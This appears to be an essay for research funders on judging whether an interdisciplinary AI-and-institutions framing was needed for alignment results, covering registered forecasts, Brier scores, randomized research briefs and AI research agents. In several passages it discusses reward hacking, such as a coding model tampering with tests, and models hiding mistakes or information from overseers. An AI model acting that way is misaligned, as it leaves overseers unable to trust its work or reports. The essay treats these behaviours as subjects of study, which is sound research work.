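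Wentworth's advice seems sound for someone choosing a topic, who can act on a rough guess about what others will miss. A funder judging a finished result should ask for evidence that capable people had tried and failed. For the concealment test, two AI-only teams that worked on the problem for three years and gave up would be far better evidence than a search that found nothing.

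## Registering predictions on which the two framings disagree

A funder can use project records and parallel discoveries to judge a result that already exists. But anyone who knows how an experiment turned out can find an institution that resembles it. If a model hides information from its overseers, the joint group can point to tax evasion, and if it volunteers information nobody asked for, the group can point to whistleblowers. The funder can avoid this problem by asking the group to register predictions before the next experiments. If the group has learned something about AI from the joint framing that AI-only researchers don't know, it should be able to predict results that those researchers would get wrong.

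### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from successful predictions than from accommodation, which means being built to fit facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts William Whewell's view that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was an illusion, because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason supports the hypothesis whenever it was proposed.

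Patrick Maher argues for the value of prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads on the last flip, but only the second person seems to have a method worth trusting. This fits weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction matters because it is evidence of something else, such as a reliable method.

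Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting, which means adjusting a theory so closely to past data that it captures accidents as well as patterns. The joint framing is highly vulnerable to overfitting, because a group can find a precedent for almost anything in the history of firms and states. Dellsén (2025) defends accommodation in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, and Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement. A funder doesn't have to settle this dispute. She can't see how many analogies the group tried before it chose one, but a forecast made in advance limits how much the group can gain from that freedom to choose.

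Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by their predictions. A programme has a hard core that its members won't give up and auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when the data contradict them. The core here is that AI and institutions share a structure. When a comparison fails, members can keep the core by saying that the model, unlike a person, had no career to worry about. Lakatos allowed this as long as the programme kept predicting new facts and some of those predictions came true. One programme defeats another by predicting new facts more successfully over the long run.

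The most useful idea for a funder comes from Alan Musgrave, who counted a prediction as novel if it did not also follow from the best rival theory. Astronomers already knew about Mercury's orbit, but Einstein's account of it qualifies because it did not follow straightforwardly from Newton's mechanics. Here the rival is AI-only research, so a prediction that both sides would make gives the funder no evidence about the framing.

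### The procedure

1. The joint team writes each prediction as a question with a measurable answer. It gives its own probability and a sentence on how the framing leads to it.
2. An outside judge, who sees only the questions, puts them in neutral terms and mixes in some from AI-only researchers. Otherwise the forecasters could guess that the joint team expects a "yes" every time.
3. About five AI-only researchers who have published on the topic answer the questions separately, without seeing the joint team's probabilities or reasons. They get the same background material, including any pilot results.
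4. Both sides time-stamp their forecasts. They can deposit them in a registry under embargo, or publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone edits the file.
5. A team with no stake in the answer runs the experiments.
6. The judge resolves each question by criteria written beforehand, still without knowing who gave which probability.

A joint team that has already run a small version of the experiment may be forecasting from its pilot results. If the AI-only researchers haven't seen those results, the comparison measures who had the data and provides little evidence about the framing.

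### From a vague prediction to a discriminating one

Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend, as when a coding model edits the tests instead of fixing the program. A joint group might start with this:

*Lessons from how organisations deal with gamed targets will help to reduce reward hacking.*

Almost any improvement would make the prediction a success, and it has no deadline. The group can fix both problems by predicting that scoring a coding model on five measures instead of one will cut tampering with the tests by at least 30% within a year. A judge can resolve this version, but it doesn't distinguish between the two framings if the joint team gives it a probability of 0.7 and the AI-only researchers, who also expect five measures to be harder to game than one, give it 0.65.

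The group then has to ask what it believes about organisations that AI researchers don't already believe about models. Suppose its answer is that managers do well to keep staff guessing about which measure will count. A cautious employee who doesn't know spreads her effort across all of them instead of staking everything on one. That leads to a third version:

*We train one copy of a named open model with a scoring rule drawn at random in each episode from a list of five, and another copy with the average of the same five. By 30 June 2027, the first copy will tamper with the tests in at least 30% fewer episodes than the second, while solving at most 2 percentage points fewer tasks.*

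The AI-only researchers object that both schemes give the same average reward. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it has no equivalent of the employee's caution. They allow that noisier rewards might make the trick harder to learn, so they predict 0.4. The joint team still predicts 0.7. The two sides now disagree about whether employees and models share a particular structure, which an experiment can test.

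Predictions can also run from models to institutions. Suppose the group finds that models hide more mistakes when the overseer who penalises them also assigns their next task. It might then predict that when hospital wards start disciplining staff for reported errors, reports will fall by at least 25% where one manager handles both discipline and rotas, and by less than 10% elsewhere. AI researchers would be poor opponents here, so the funder should ask people who study hospitals and haven't heard of the finding about models. This is a harder test of the joint framing than applying an idea from management to models. If such an idea works, it may have been only a borrowed tool, but that explanation is less plausible when hospital researchers learn something new from a finding about models.

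### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the joint team registers eight predictions and gives each a probability of 0.7, while the AI-only side gives each 0.4. Six come true. Each success is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as probable on the joint team's forecasts as on the other side's, and each failure is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 times as probable. If the predictions are independent, the likelihood ratio is

1.75^6 × 0.5^2 ≈ 7

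Each side gets its own Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities it gave and the outcomes, so a lower score is better. An outcome counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't.

Joint team: (6 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7²)/8 = 0.19

AI-only side: (6 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.4²)/8 = 0.31

With only eight predictions, one or two outcomes can change the ratio substantially. It would be about 2 with five successes instead of six, and 0.6 with four, which slightly favours the AI-only side. Still, if the AI-only forecasts were right, six or more successes would occur only about 5% of the time.

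Correlation between predictions weakens the evidence more. Suppose the eight predictions are really four pairs whose members always succeed or fail together. Six successes and two failures then count as three independent successes and one failure, and the ratio falls to 1.75³ × 0.5, or about 2.7. If all six successes came from testing one idea on six models, and both failures from testing another idea on two, the results count as only one success and one failure. The ratio is then about 0.9, so six successes out of eight are very weak evidence against the joint team.

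Milder correlation also weakens the evidence. The beta-binomial distribution is a standard model for yes-or-no events that tend to go the same way. Under that model, a correlation of 0.1 between any two predictions cuts the ratio from 7 to about 3, and a correlation of 0.3 cuts it to about 1.6. The Brier scores stay at 0.19 and 0.31 in these cases, so they can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The judge should sort related predictions into groups before the experiments start and treat each group as little more than one prediction.

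### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent attempt to settle a scientific dispute this way is an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design a test together. It tested global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. According to the first theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. According to the second, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and it probably arises towards the back of the cortex.

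Supporters of both theories and a neutral group, the Cogitate consortium, agreed on three predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan two years before the results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported on 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data.

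Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both at the predicted times. Integrated information theorists predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture stayed visible, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it, enough for that prediction to pass. But they also predicted sustained synchrony between areas at the back, which the researchers didn't find.

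Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to judge the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the same data. A follow-up is under way. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe how they will test the theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

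The two camps weighted the predictions by importance but had no agreed way to add up the evidence, and Ferrante and colleagues call for a quantitative framework for doing so. If each side had assigned probabilities to the possible results, researchers could have calculated a likelihood ratio and seen that one test was weak. Integrated information theorists had predicted that adding prefrontal data would not help a computer work out what a person was seeing. It didn't help, but that result was equally consistent with workspace theory.

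A likelihood ratio favours one side even when both forecast badly. The important finding in the Cogitate study was that both theories had failed on something central. A funder should therefore also look at the Brier scores. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and a joint team that can't beat that has shown little, however badly the other side did.

### How well people and models forecast research

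The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt set up the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect forecasts before a study's results are known, partly because people tend to find any result obvious afterwards. It now lists 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses the 53,298 forecasts made for the platform's first 100 projects. The average forecast was a good guide to the real effect, though too high. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people were consistently good, and DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving their forecasts more weight.

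On expertise, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite. Scientists who knew the field forecast better, as did those who were interdisciplinary or used simple models. Given this conflict, a funder should choose AI-only forecasters by past accuracy rather than seniority where she can. The finding about interdisciplinary scientists also suggests that a joint team might win because people who read widely forecast better, even if AI and institutions share no structure. Putting AI-only researchers who know some economics on the opposing panel would help rule this out.

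Language models can provide additional forecasts with little effort, and several groups have tested them on AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Standard models did no better than chance on 1,585 pairs, but a version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier results and given a search tool for papers chose correctly 77% of the time. It was 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model that scored 77.1% on their own set of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

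Newer models can do something similar without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect performance. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and the real outcomes explained about half of the variation in its predictions. All five underestimated large effects, which is a serious weakness here because a prediction on which the two framings disagree often concerns a large effect that most people don't expect.

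Results in other sciences are mixed. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had models forecast the results of registered studies. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other studies. The models gave wider ranges where their errors were larger. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were. Human experts in the same test were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they thought unpredictable and 80% on those they thought predictable.

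A model can't replace the AI-only panel, because it was also trained on the economics literature. But if it matches the joint team's score without being given the framing, the team's advantage probably came from already-published knowledge.

### Safe bets, weak opponents and missing results

A joint team can improve its score by adding predictions that nearly everyone expects to come true. Suppose it adds ten and gives each a probability of 0.95, while the AI-only researchers give each 0.85. If all ten come true, the likelihood ratio is about 3 in the joint team's favor, but the funder has learned only that the AI-only researchers were more cautious. The judge can prevent this by setting a minimum gap between the two probabilities, say 0.25, and dropping any prediction with a smaller gap before the experiments begin.

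Weak opponents are harder to spot. In the scoring example, the AI-only side's Brier score of 0.31 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Against a forecaster who did that, the joint team's likelihood ratio would be only 2.7, so much of its ratio of 7 came from the AI-only side's bad forecasts.

In a real example, Wen and colleagues compared their system with 25 experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The system was right on 29 pairs and the experts' majority vote on 22, which is about chance. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each forecast. Using the best-performing expert for each topic instead raised the human score to 27. Wen and colleagues picked those experts after seeing the results, which inflates the human score, but the comparison suggests how much the result depends on which humans the system is compared with.

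A funder can let a known sceptic of the joint framing choose the AI-only panel. The funder should pay the forecasters for accuracy and give them days instead of minutes. The funder should also report how the joint team's forecasts compared with answering 50% to every question and with a language model's forecasts.

Missing results can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the joint team registered twelve predictions, but researchers finished the experiments for only the eight in the example. If the other four would all have failed, the true ratio is 7 × 0.5^4, or about 0.4, and the evidence favours the AI-only side. This can happen without bad motives, because researchers tend to lose interest in an experiment once early signs are poor.

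Some predictions normally go unscored. Results were available for only 66 of the 100 projects that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions drawn from research plans and could use only 1,459, mostly because the finished papers didn't report a unique number that answered the question. She had the matches between questions and results checked without reference to the forecasts, so nobody could keep a question because a model had done well on it. A funder can do the same, and can set aside the money for every experiment at the start. If there isn't enough money for all of them, the judge should choose at random which to run. If any are unfinished at the deadline, she should calculate the score twice, once as if they had all succeeded and once as if they had all failed.

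### Forecasting well and being needed

Even an honestly calculated ratio of 7 compares only two sets of forecasts. The funder wants a different and usually smaller ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the result needed the framing than if it didn't. The AI-only researchers gave the random scoring rule a 40% chance of cutting tampering by 30%. Many laboratories would run a cheap experiment with those odds and so would have found the remedy themselves. Good forecasts show that the framing is informative, but AI-only researchers could still have reached the same result by trial and error.

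The exercise can also be unfair to the joint team. The AI-only researchers didn't have to think of the random scoring rule, because the question already included it. If the joint framing is useful mainly because it suggests experiments that nobody else would consider, a forecasting contest won't measure most of its value.

The predictions concern future experiments, but the invented concealment test already exists. A funder might think a score this lopsided has a 60% chance of occurring if the test needed the framing and a 40% chance if it didn't, since an informative framing can forecast well even if other people would have devised the test without it. She should then use a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 7 when she updates her probability that the test needed the framing.

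She can get better evidence by adding a step at the beginning. Before the AI-only researchers see any questions, each of them lists the twenty experiments on reward hacking that they or their colleagues are most likely to run in the next two years, and the judge seals the lists. If the random scoring rule is on three of the five lists, AI-only research was probably going to test it. If it is on none of them, and the researchers give it a 5% chance of working when they see it, a success would be much stronger evidence that they would have missed the remedy. Two years later, the judge can check how many of the experiments they ran had been on their lists. If only a third had been, an experiment's absence from the lists is weak evidence that they would not have run it.

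## Running the joint and the AI-only approach side by side

Forecasts show what two groups of researchers expect, but a funder wants to know what each would produce. If she plans before any results exist, she can find out by following up rejected applicants, comparing proposals on either side of a funding line, drawing lots, or giving similar teams the same problem with different briefs. These methods are listed roughly from least to most expensive, and the more expensive ones tend to give stronger evidence.

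### Rejected applicants

The cheapest design uses only applicants a funder has already rejected. Two or three years after a grant round, the funder looks up what became of their projects. Suppose she rejected 20 joint proposals. Six of the teams produced the promised result with other money, and someone else published an equivalent result for four more, so half of the results arrived without her grant.

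Asking applicants beforehand is a poor substitute for running both approaches. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, for example, invites research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", so applicants have an incentive to say that their research depends on the money even if it doesn't.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a large pool of rejected applicants. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. This left 41 applicants rejected at the final stage and about 700 rejected earlier. One award went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information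 shape behaviour and plan to design institutions around deployed AI systems. The call, *The Alignment Project*, had encouraged researchers who had never considered alignment, so the rejected applicants probably include other newcomers from the social sciences.

A follow-up could show how much the money mattered, and to whom. If most of the rejected computer scientists carried on with their projects while most of the rejected economists went back to economics, grants would matter more for attracting outsiders than for keeping insiders at work. But it couldn't show whether the joint framing mattered, because applicants keep that framing even without a grant. Comparing winners with the 41 near misses would also understate what the programme did, because institute staff had helped everyone on the shortlist improve their plans and budgets.

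A funder can also use abandoned proposals to estimate how often AI-only researchers reach the same results independently. Few people outside the funder's office have read these proposals, so an AI-only team that later publishes the same result probably found it independently. Suppose 40 joint teams drop their projects after a rejection, and AI-only researchers publish six of the proposed results within three years. That implies a rediscovery rate of about 5% a year, and the estimate avoids the usual problem that rivals stop looking once a result is public. The true rate for good ideas may be higher, since people tend to abandon their weaker ones. The funder should ask on the application form for permission to use proposals this way, because applicants may not give it afterwards.

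UK AISI would need a new programme to try this. In February 2026 it expected to open another round that summer, but according to its Alignment Project page, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely. It does have a second pool of applicants to follow up, from the over 300 applications it received for the 20 awards in its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Those grants are for protecting the societal systems where people are deploying AI, so the applicants may include more people who study institutions.

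### Close calls and coin tosses

Rejected proposals are weaker on average than funded ones, so the rejected applicants might have achieved less even with a grant. A funder can reduce this difference by comparing only the proposals that finished just above and just below the funding line, which reviewers can rarely tell apart. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. If grant panels are as inconsistent, luck largely decides which borderline proposals get money.

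In the Alignment Project, an evaluator might compare the ten lowest-ranked projects that received funding with the ten highest-ranked that didn't. She would need the reviewers' scores from before the moderation board met, because the board took part in the final assessment. Twenty projects would give her a rough idea of the funding's effect but almost no evidence about the effect of the joint framing, since perhaps three or four would be joint projects.

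Drawing lots removes the remaining difference in quality, except for differences due to chance. Reviewers set aside the clear winners and the clear losers, and the funder draws from the rest. To compare the two approaches, she can pair a joint proposal with an AI-only proposal of similar score, budget and topic, and toss a coin to decide which to fund. Later she estimates the value of everything both teams produced, because the losing team may have done its project anyway. Suppose the two teams' combined work is worth 9 on average when the joint team wins the toss and 7 when the AI-only team wins. Funding the joint team instead of the AI-only team then added 2 on average.

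With a dozen pairs, that difference could easily be luck. It also reflects everything else that distinguishes the two groups, including their people and contacts, as well as the framing. A funder choosing between two groups may not mind, since she has to accept each group as a whole. But to test a joint group's claim that its framing produced the result, she needs a design that varies only the framing.

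### Four briefs for one problem

To isolate the effect of the framing, a funder can recruit teams that will accept any brief, give them all the same problem, and choose each team's brief at random. The problem might again be how to detect concealment.

A joint brief and an AI-only brief aren't enough. The joint brief comes with extra reading, some of it useful theory, and this could help a team even if AI and institutions had nothing in common. Four briefs can separate these effects. The success rates here are invented:

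| Brief | What each team receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only | The problem and a survey of AI research | 20% |
| Unrelated material | The same, plus 40 pages on soil chemistry | 22% |
| Borrowed tools | The problem and survey, plus 40 pages of theorems and methods from economics and law | 29% |
| Joint framing | The problem and survey, plus 40 pages with the same tools and the case that AI and institutions share a structure | 30% |

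The gap between unrelated material and AI-only measures the effect of having more, and stranger, things to read, which could be negative if the reading wastes time. The gap between borrowed tools and unrelated material measures what the theorems contribute, and the gap between joint framing and borrowed tools measures the effect of assuming shared structure. With these numbers, the joint brief beats the AI-only brief by 10 percentage points. A funder who had tried only those two briefs would have credited the framing with all 10 points, though it accounts for only 1.

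The two briefs that contain tools might each spend 25 pages on them. The joint brief would use the other 15 pages to compare firms with models, while the borrowed-tools brief would use them to apply the tools to firms alone. The AI-only teams must be free to look up economics, as real AI researchers do. If the funder forbade this, she would credit the framing with tools that those teams would have found anyway.

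This design may undervalue the joint framing. Researchers who have thought about institutions for ten years are unlikely to accept a randomly assigned brief, and nobody can catch up with them by reading 40 pages.

Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, made a similar comparison using a language model instead of teams. They had GPT-5 propose methods for 30 machine-learning problems under four conditions: with no extra material, with methods from the same branch of machine learning, with methods their system had chosen from all seven branches to match the problem, and with methods drawn at random. A second model judged which proposals were more novel. It chose the proposals made with matched material on 60% of problems when the alternative used no material, on 67% when it used same-branch material, and on only 47% when it used random material. None of these differences was statistically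 significant. Still, without the random condition, the results would have seemed to support well-chosen analogies, even though any varied material might have worked as well.

The kind of unrelated material matters too. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that adding sonnets to a prompt made a model's product ideas only slightly more varied, while adding personas and practical constraints had a larger effect. Sonnets would therefore be too weak a control for 40 pages of economics. The table uses soil chemistry because technical material of similar difficulty would be a fairer control.

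None of the briefs can supply what an outsider brings. Jeppesen and Lakhani, in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to outside solvers. More than 12,000 scientists were involved, and the companies reviewed solutions without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the field of the problem. That is a good reason to fund economists and lawyers who want to work on alignment, but a weaker reason to assign them to it, because these solvers chose their own problems and many probably already had an idea of how to solve them.

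It also isn't clear that outsiders succeed by finding shared structure. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) found that solvers relied mainly on existing solutions. An outsider who applies a ready-made method from her own field is supplying a borrowed tool. A funder could measure the outsider's contribution separately by adding an economist to half the teams under each brief.

### How many teams it takes

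Suppose a funder wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p1 and p0, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of teams she needs under each brief is about

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

For 30% against 20%, that gives

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Four briefs would take 1,160 teams. Shallow Review estimates that the whole joint field has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers. Even if every applicant to the Alignment Project had agreed to take part, there would have been too few. A successful trial would still show only that the probability of necessity lies between one third and 1.

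The number of teams needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting the 1-point gap between the joint framing and borrowed tools would take about 33,000 teams per brief. With only ten teams per brief, the success rate would have to jump from 20% to more than 70% before the funder could expect to notice. She can detect smaller effects by having experts score the results instead of counting successes. If the joint teams scored half a standard deviation higher, 63 teams per brief would be enough, but that would be a remarkable improvement from 40 pages of reading.

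So a trial with human teams is realistic only as a pilot. A few teams per brief could still show where AI-only researchers get stuck, and whether a joint team gets past that point because of something in its brief. This evidence should be grouped with the notebooks and code histories, since success rates from so few teams mean very little.

### AI agents as research subjects

AI research agents, which read papers, write code and run experiments with little supervision, could supply the extra researchers needed to run both approaches. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier work,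 proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and tested the result on several benchmarks. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The conditions were unequal because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the human researchers spent up to eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

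A team of five agents costs $960 for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, not counting computer hardware. Running 1,160 teams would cost about $1.1 million, less than eight grants of $150,000.

Running each problem more times can't make up for having too few problems, however. Suppose the joint framing raises success by 10 points on average, but the effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points. The funder would then need at least 32 different problems, so ten alignment failures wouldn't be enough even with unlimited runs on each.

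Two experiments have varied the direction agents start from. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. They then tested three kinds of team on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Some teams got no human idea, some shared one, and some got five different ideas. The teams with five ideas began with more variety but lost that advantage within about 20 attempts, and the teams with none finished slightly ahead.

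An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents given different starting directions improved faster and finished with higher scores than nine that chose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. But the agents on each team shared their findings, so the experiment compared only one team with another. The type of direction may also explain the conflict. Wen and colleagues used vague directions and found in preliminary tests that specific ideas worked much worse, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied detailed human proposals.

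Both experiments used directions from within machine learning, so neither tested the joint framing. But they suggest that a brief will have little lasting effect on agents that get a score after every attempt. If five human ideas stop mattering after 20 attempts, the influence of a 40-page brief about firms may not last much longer. A funder should therefore record both the proposals each team makes before seeing any scores and its final result. She should also give every team the same number of attempts, because the best of 150 attempts will usually beat the best of 20.

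Agents do much worse without a benchmark to guide them. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the underlying model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

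The agents handled all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but their judgement was poor. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model and found similar faults.

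If nearly every agent fails, a trial can't distinguish a good brief from a bad one. Telling a 2% success rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 runs per brief, and experts would have to read all the papers. For open-ended problems, comparing the agents' opening hypotheses would be more sensible, since these were the stronger part of their work. The funder could check how often AI-only agents propose the joint group's central idea.

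### Known answers, narrow searches and partial graders

The answer may already be in an agent's training data. A current model asked how to train on conflicting preferences could propose Nash learning for that reason, whichever brief it received. All four briefs would then lead to good answers, and the joint framing would look useless. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using unpublished questions. A funder could do the same if the joint group sent her its question before publishing the answer. She could also use an older model without internet access, but it would do weaker research.

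An agent given an AI-only brief still has the economics and law it learned in training, which are hard to remove. It may use a theorem from those fields that a human AI researcher has never heard of. That would make the joint framing look less necessary than it is for human researchers.

Agents also search more narrowly than people do, which could have the opposite effect. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five agent designs and five models. Within an area, the agents' ideas were more alike than human papers were, and they stayed closer to the agents' starting papers than later human work did. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Si and others, in which only about 200 of 4,000 AI-generated ideas were distinct. If a hundred AI-only agents all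 miss an idea, they may have missed it for the same reason, and a more varied human field might have found it. Agents that stay close to their starting material may also follow a joint brief more faithfully than people would, which would exaggerate the brief's effect.

Graders can favour one framing. A supporter of joint studies will enjoy a comparison with tax inspectors, and a sceptic may mark it down. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Summaries that hide a result's source, like those for coding parallel work, would help here too. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), a model wrote similar summaries of product ideas. Some of the ideas borrowed a feature from an unrelated object, such as a cactus for a backpack, and the summaries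 left out the analogy. A funder could ask her graders to guess which brief each summary came from. If they guess much better than chance, the summaries have not hidden the source.

Even unbiased graders disagree, so each result needs several of them. In the study by Si and others, reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time. Benchmark scores avoid this disagreement, but they limit the trial to failures that people already know how to measure.

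## Turning the evidence into a funding decision

To decide on a grant, a funder needs to estimate from this evidence the probability that the team needed the joint framing and the rate at which AI-only research would have reached the same result. She can then combine these estimates with the result's value and cost to calculate the credit per pound and compare it with other grants.

### Combining the evidence

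It is easy to count one piece of evidence towards both estimates. Suppose a careful search finds no AI-only parallel to the invented concealment test. The funder rightly lowers her rediscovery rate. If she then also raises the probability that the team needed the framing, because nobody else got there, she has credited the group twice for one empty search. She can avoid this by deciding in advance where each kind of evidence goes:

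| Evidence | Estimate it informs |
|---|---|
| Drafts, notebooks, code history, interviews | Probability that the team needed the framing |
| Registered predictions | Probability that the team needed the framing |
| Trials in which teams get different briefs | Probability that the team needed the framing |
| Parallel AI-only work, abandoned proposals | Rediscovery rate |
| Sealed lists of experiments AI-only researchers plan to run | Rediscovery rate |

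She started at 30%, and the notebook entry, with a likelihood ratio of 3, took her to 56%. The group's forecasts add a ratio of 1.5. She has also run a small pilot, in which three teams worked from the borrowed-tools brief. One of them thought of having a model report to two overseers. She judges that outcome twice as likely if the framing was unnecessary, so its ratio is 0.5. In odds:

0.3/0.7 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.96

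That is a probability of 49%, which she can round to 50%. She leaves out the interview and the paper's introduction, which only repeat the notebook entry. If the successful forecasts also came from the comparison with tax inspectors, she should move the 1.5 closer to 1.

### An invented grant from start to finish

The joint group produced the concealment test with £200,000 from the funder. The test is worth 2 units a month to its users, or 24 a year. The funder expects it to stay useful for five years, after which models will have changed too much for it to work.

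If AI-only research had a 30% chance of reaching the test each year, there is a 70% chance that it would still be missing after one year, 49% after two and 17% after five. Adding up these chances continuously over the five years gives the expected time that users would have gone without it. For a yearly rate r and a useful life of T years,

years gained = [1 − (1 − r)^T] / [−ln(1 − r)]

At 30% a year, the joint work gains about 2.3 years, and at 60% it gains about 1.1. The funder then multiplies the gain by the 50% probability that the framing produced the result, rather than the team or a borrowed tool.

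| AI-only rate | Years gained | Years due to the framing | Units due to the framing | Units per £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 28 | 14 |
| 60% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13 | 6.5 |

The other half of the gain also came from the grant, so the funder should count the whole gain when deciding whether to back the same people again. She should use the halved figure when deciding whether to back the framing, for instance by paying new groups to adopt it.

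If she thinks the two rates are equally likely, she should average the years gained, not the rates. That gives 1.7 years, and about 10 units per £100,000 for the framing. The 50% is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, the credit ranges from about 4 to 19 units per £100,000. She should report the 10 with that range and note that each of the two estimates can roughly double or halve the answer.

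A real evaluation shows how wide such a range can be even with good access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, so the choice of method mattered more than the statistical noise. METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

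The simple multiplication gives the joint group too little credit because it ignores a link between the two estimates. If the team needed the framing, AI-only researchers probably find the problem hard too. Suppose the AI-only rate is 20% if the framing was necessary and 45% if it wasn't. The years gained are then 3.0 and 1.6 respectively, which still average 2.3. But the framing earns credit only in the first case, so it should get half of 3.0, or 1.5 years, instead of half of 2.3. A funder who has reason to believe in such a link should estimate the rate separately for each case.

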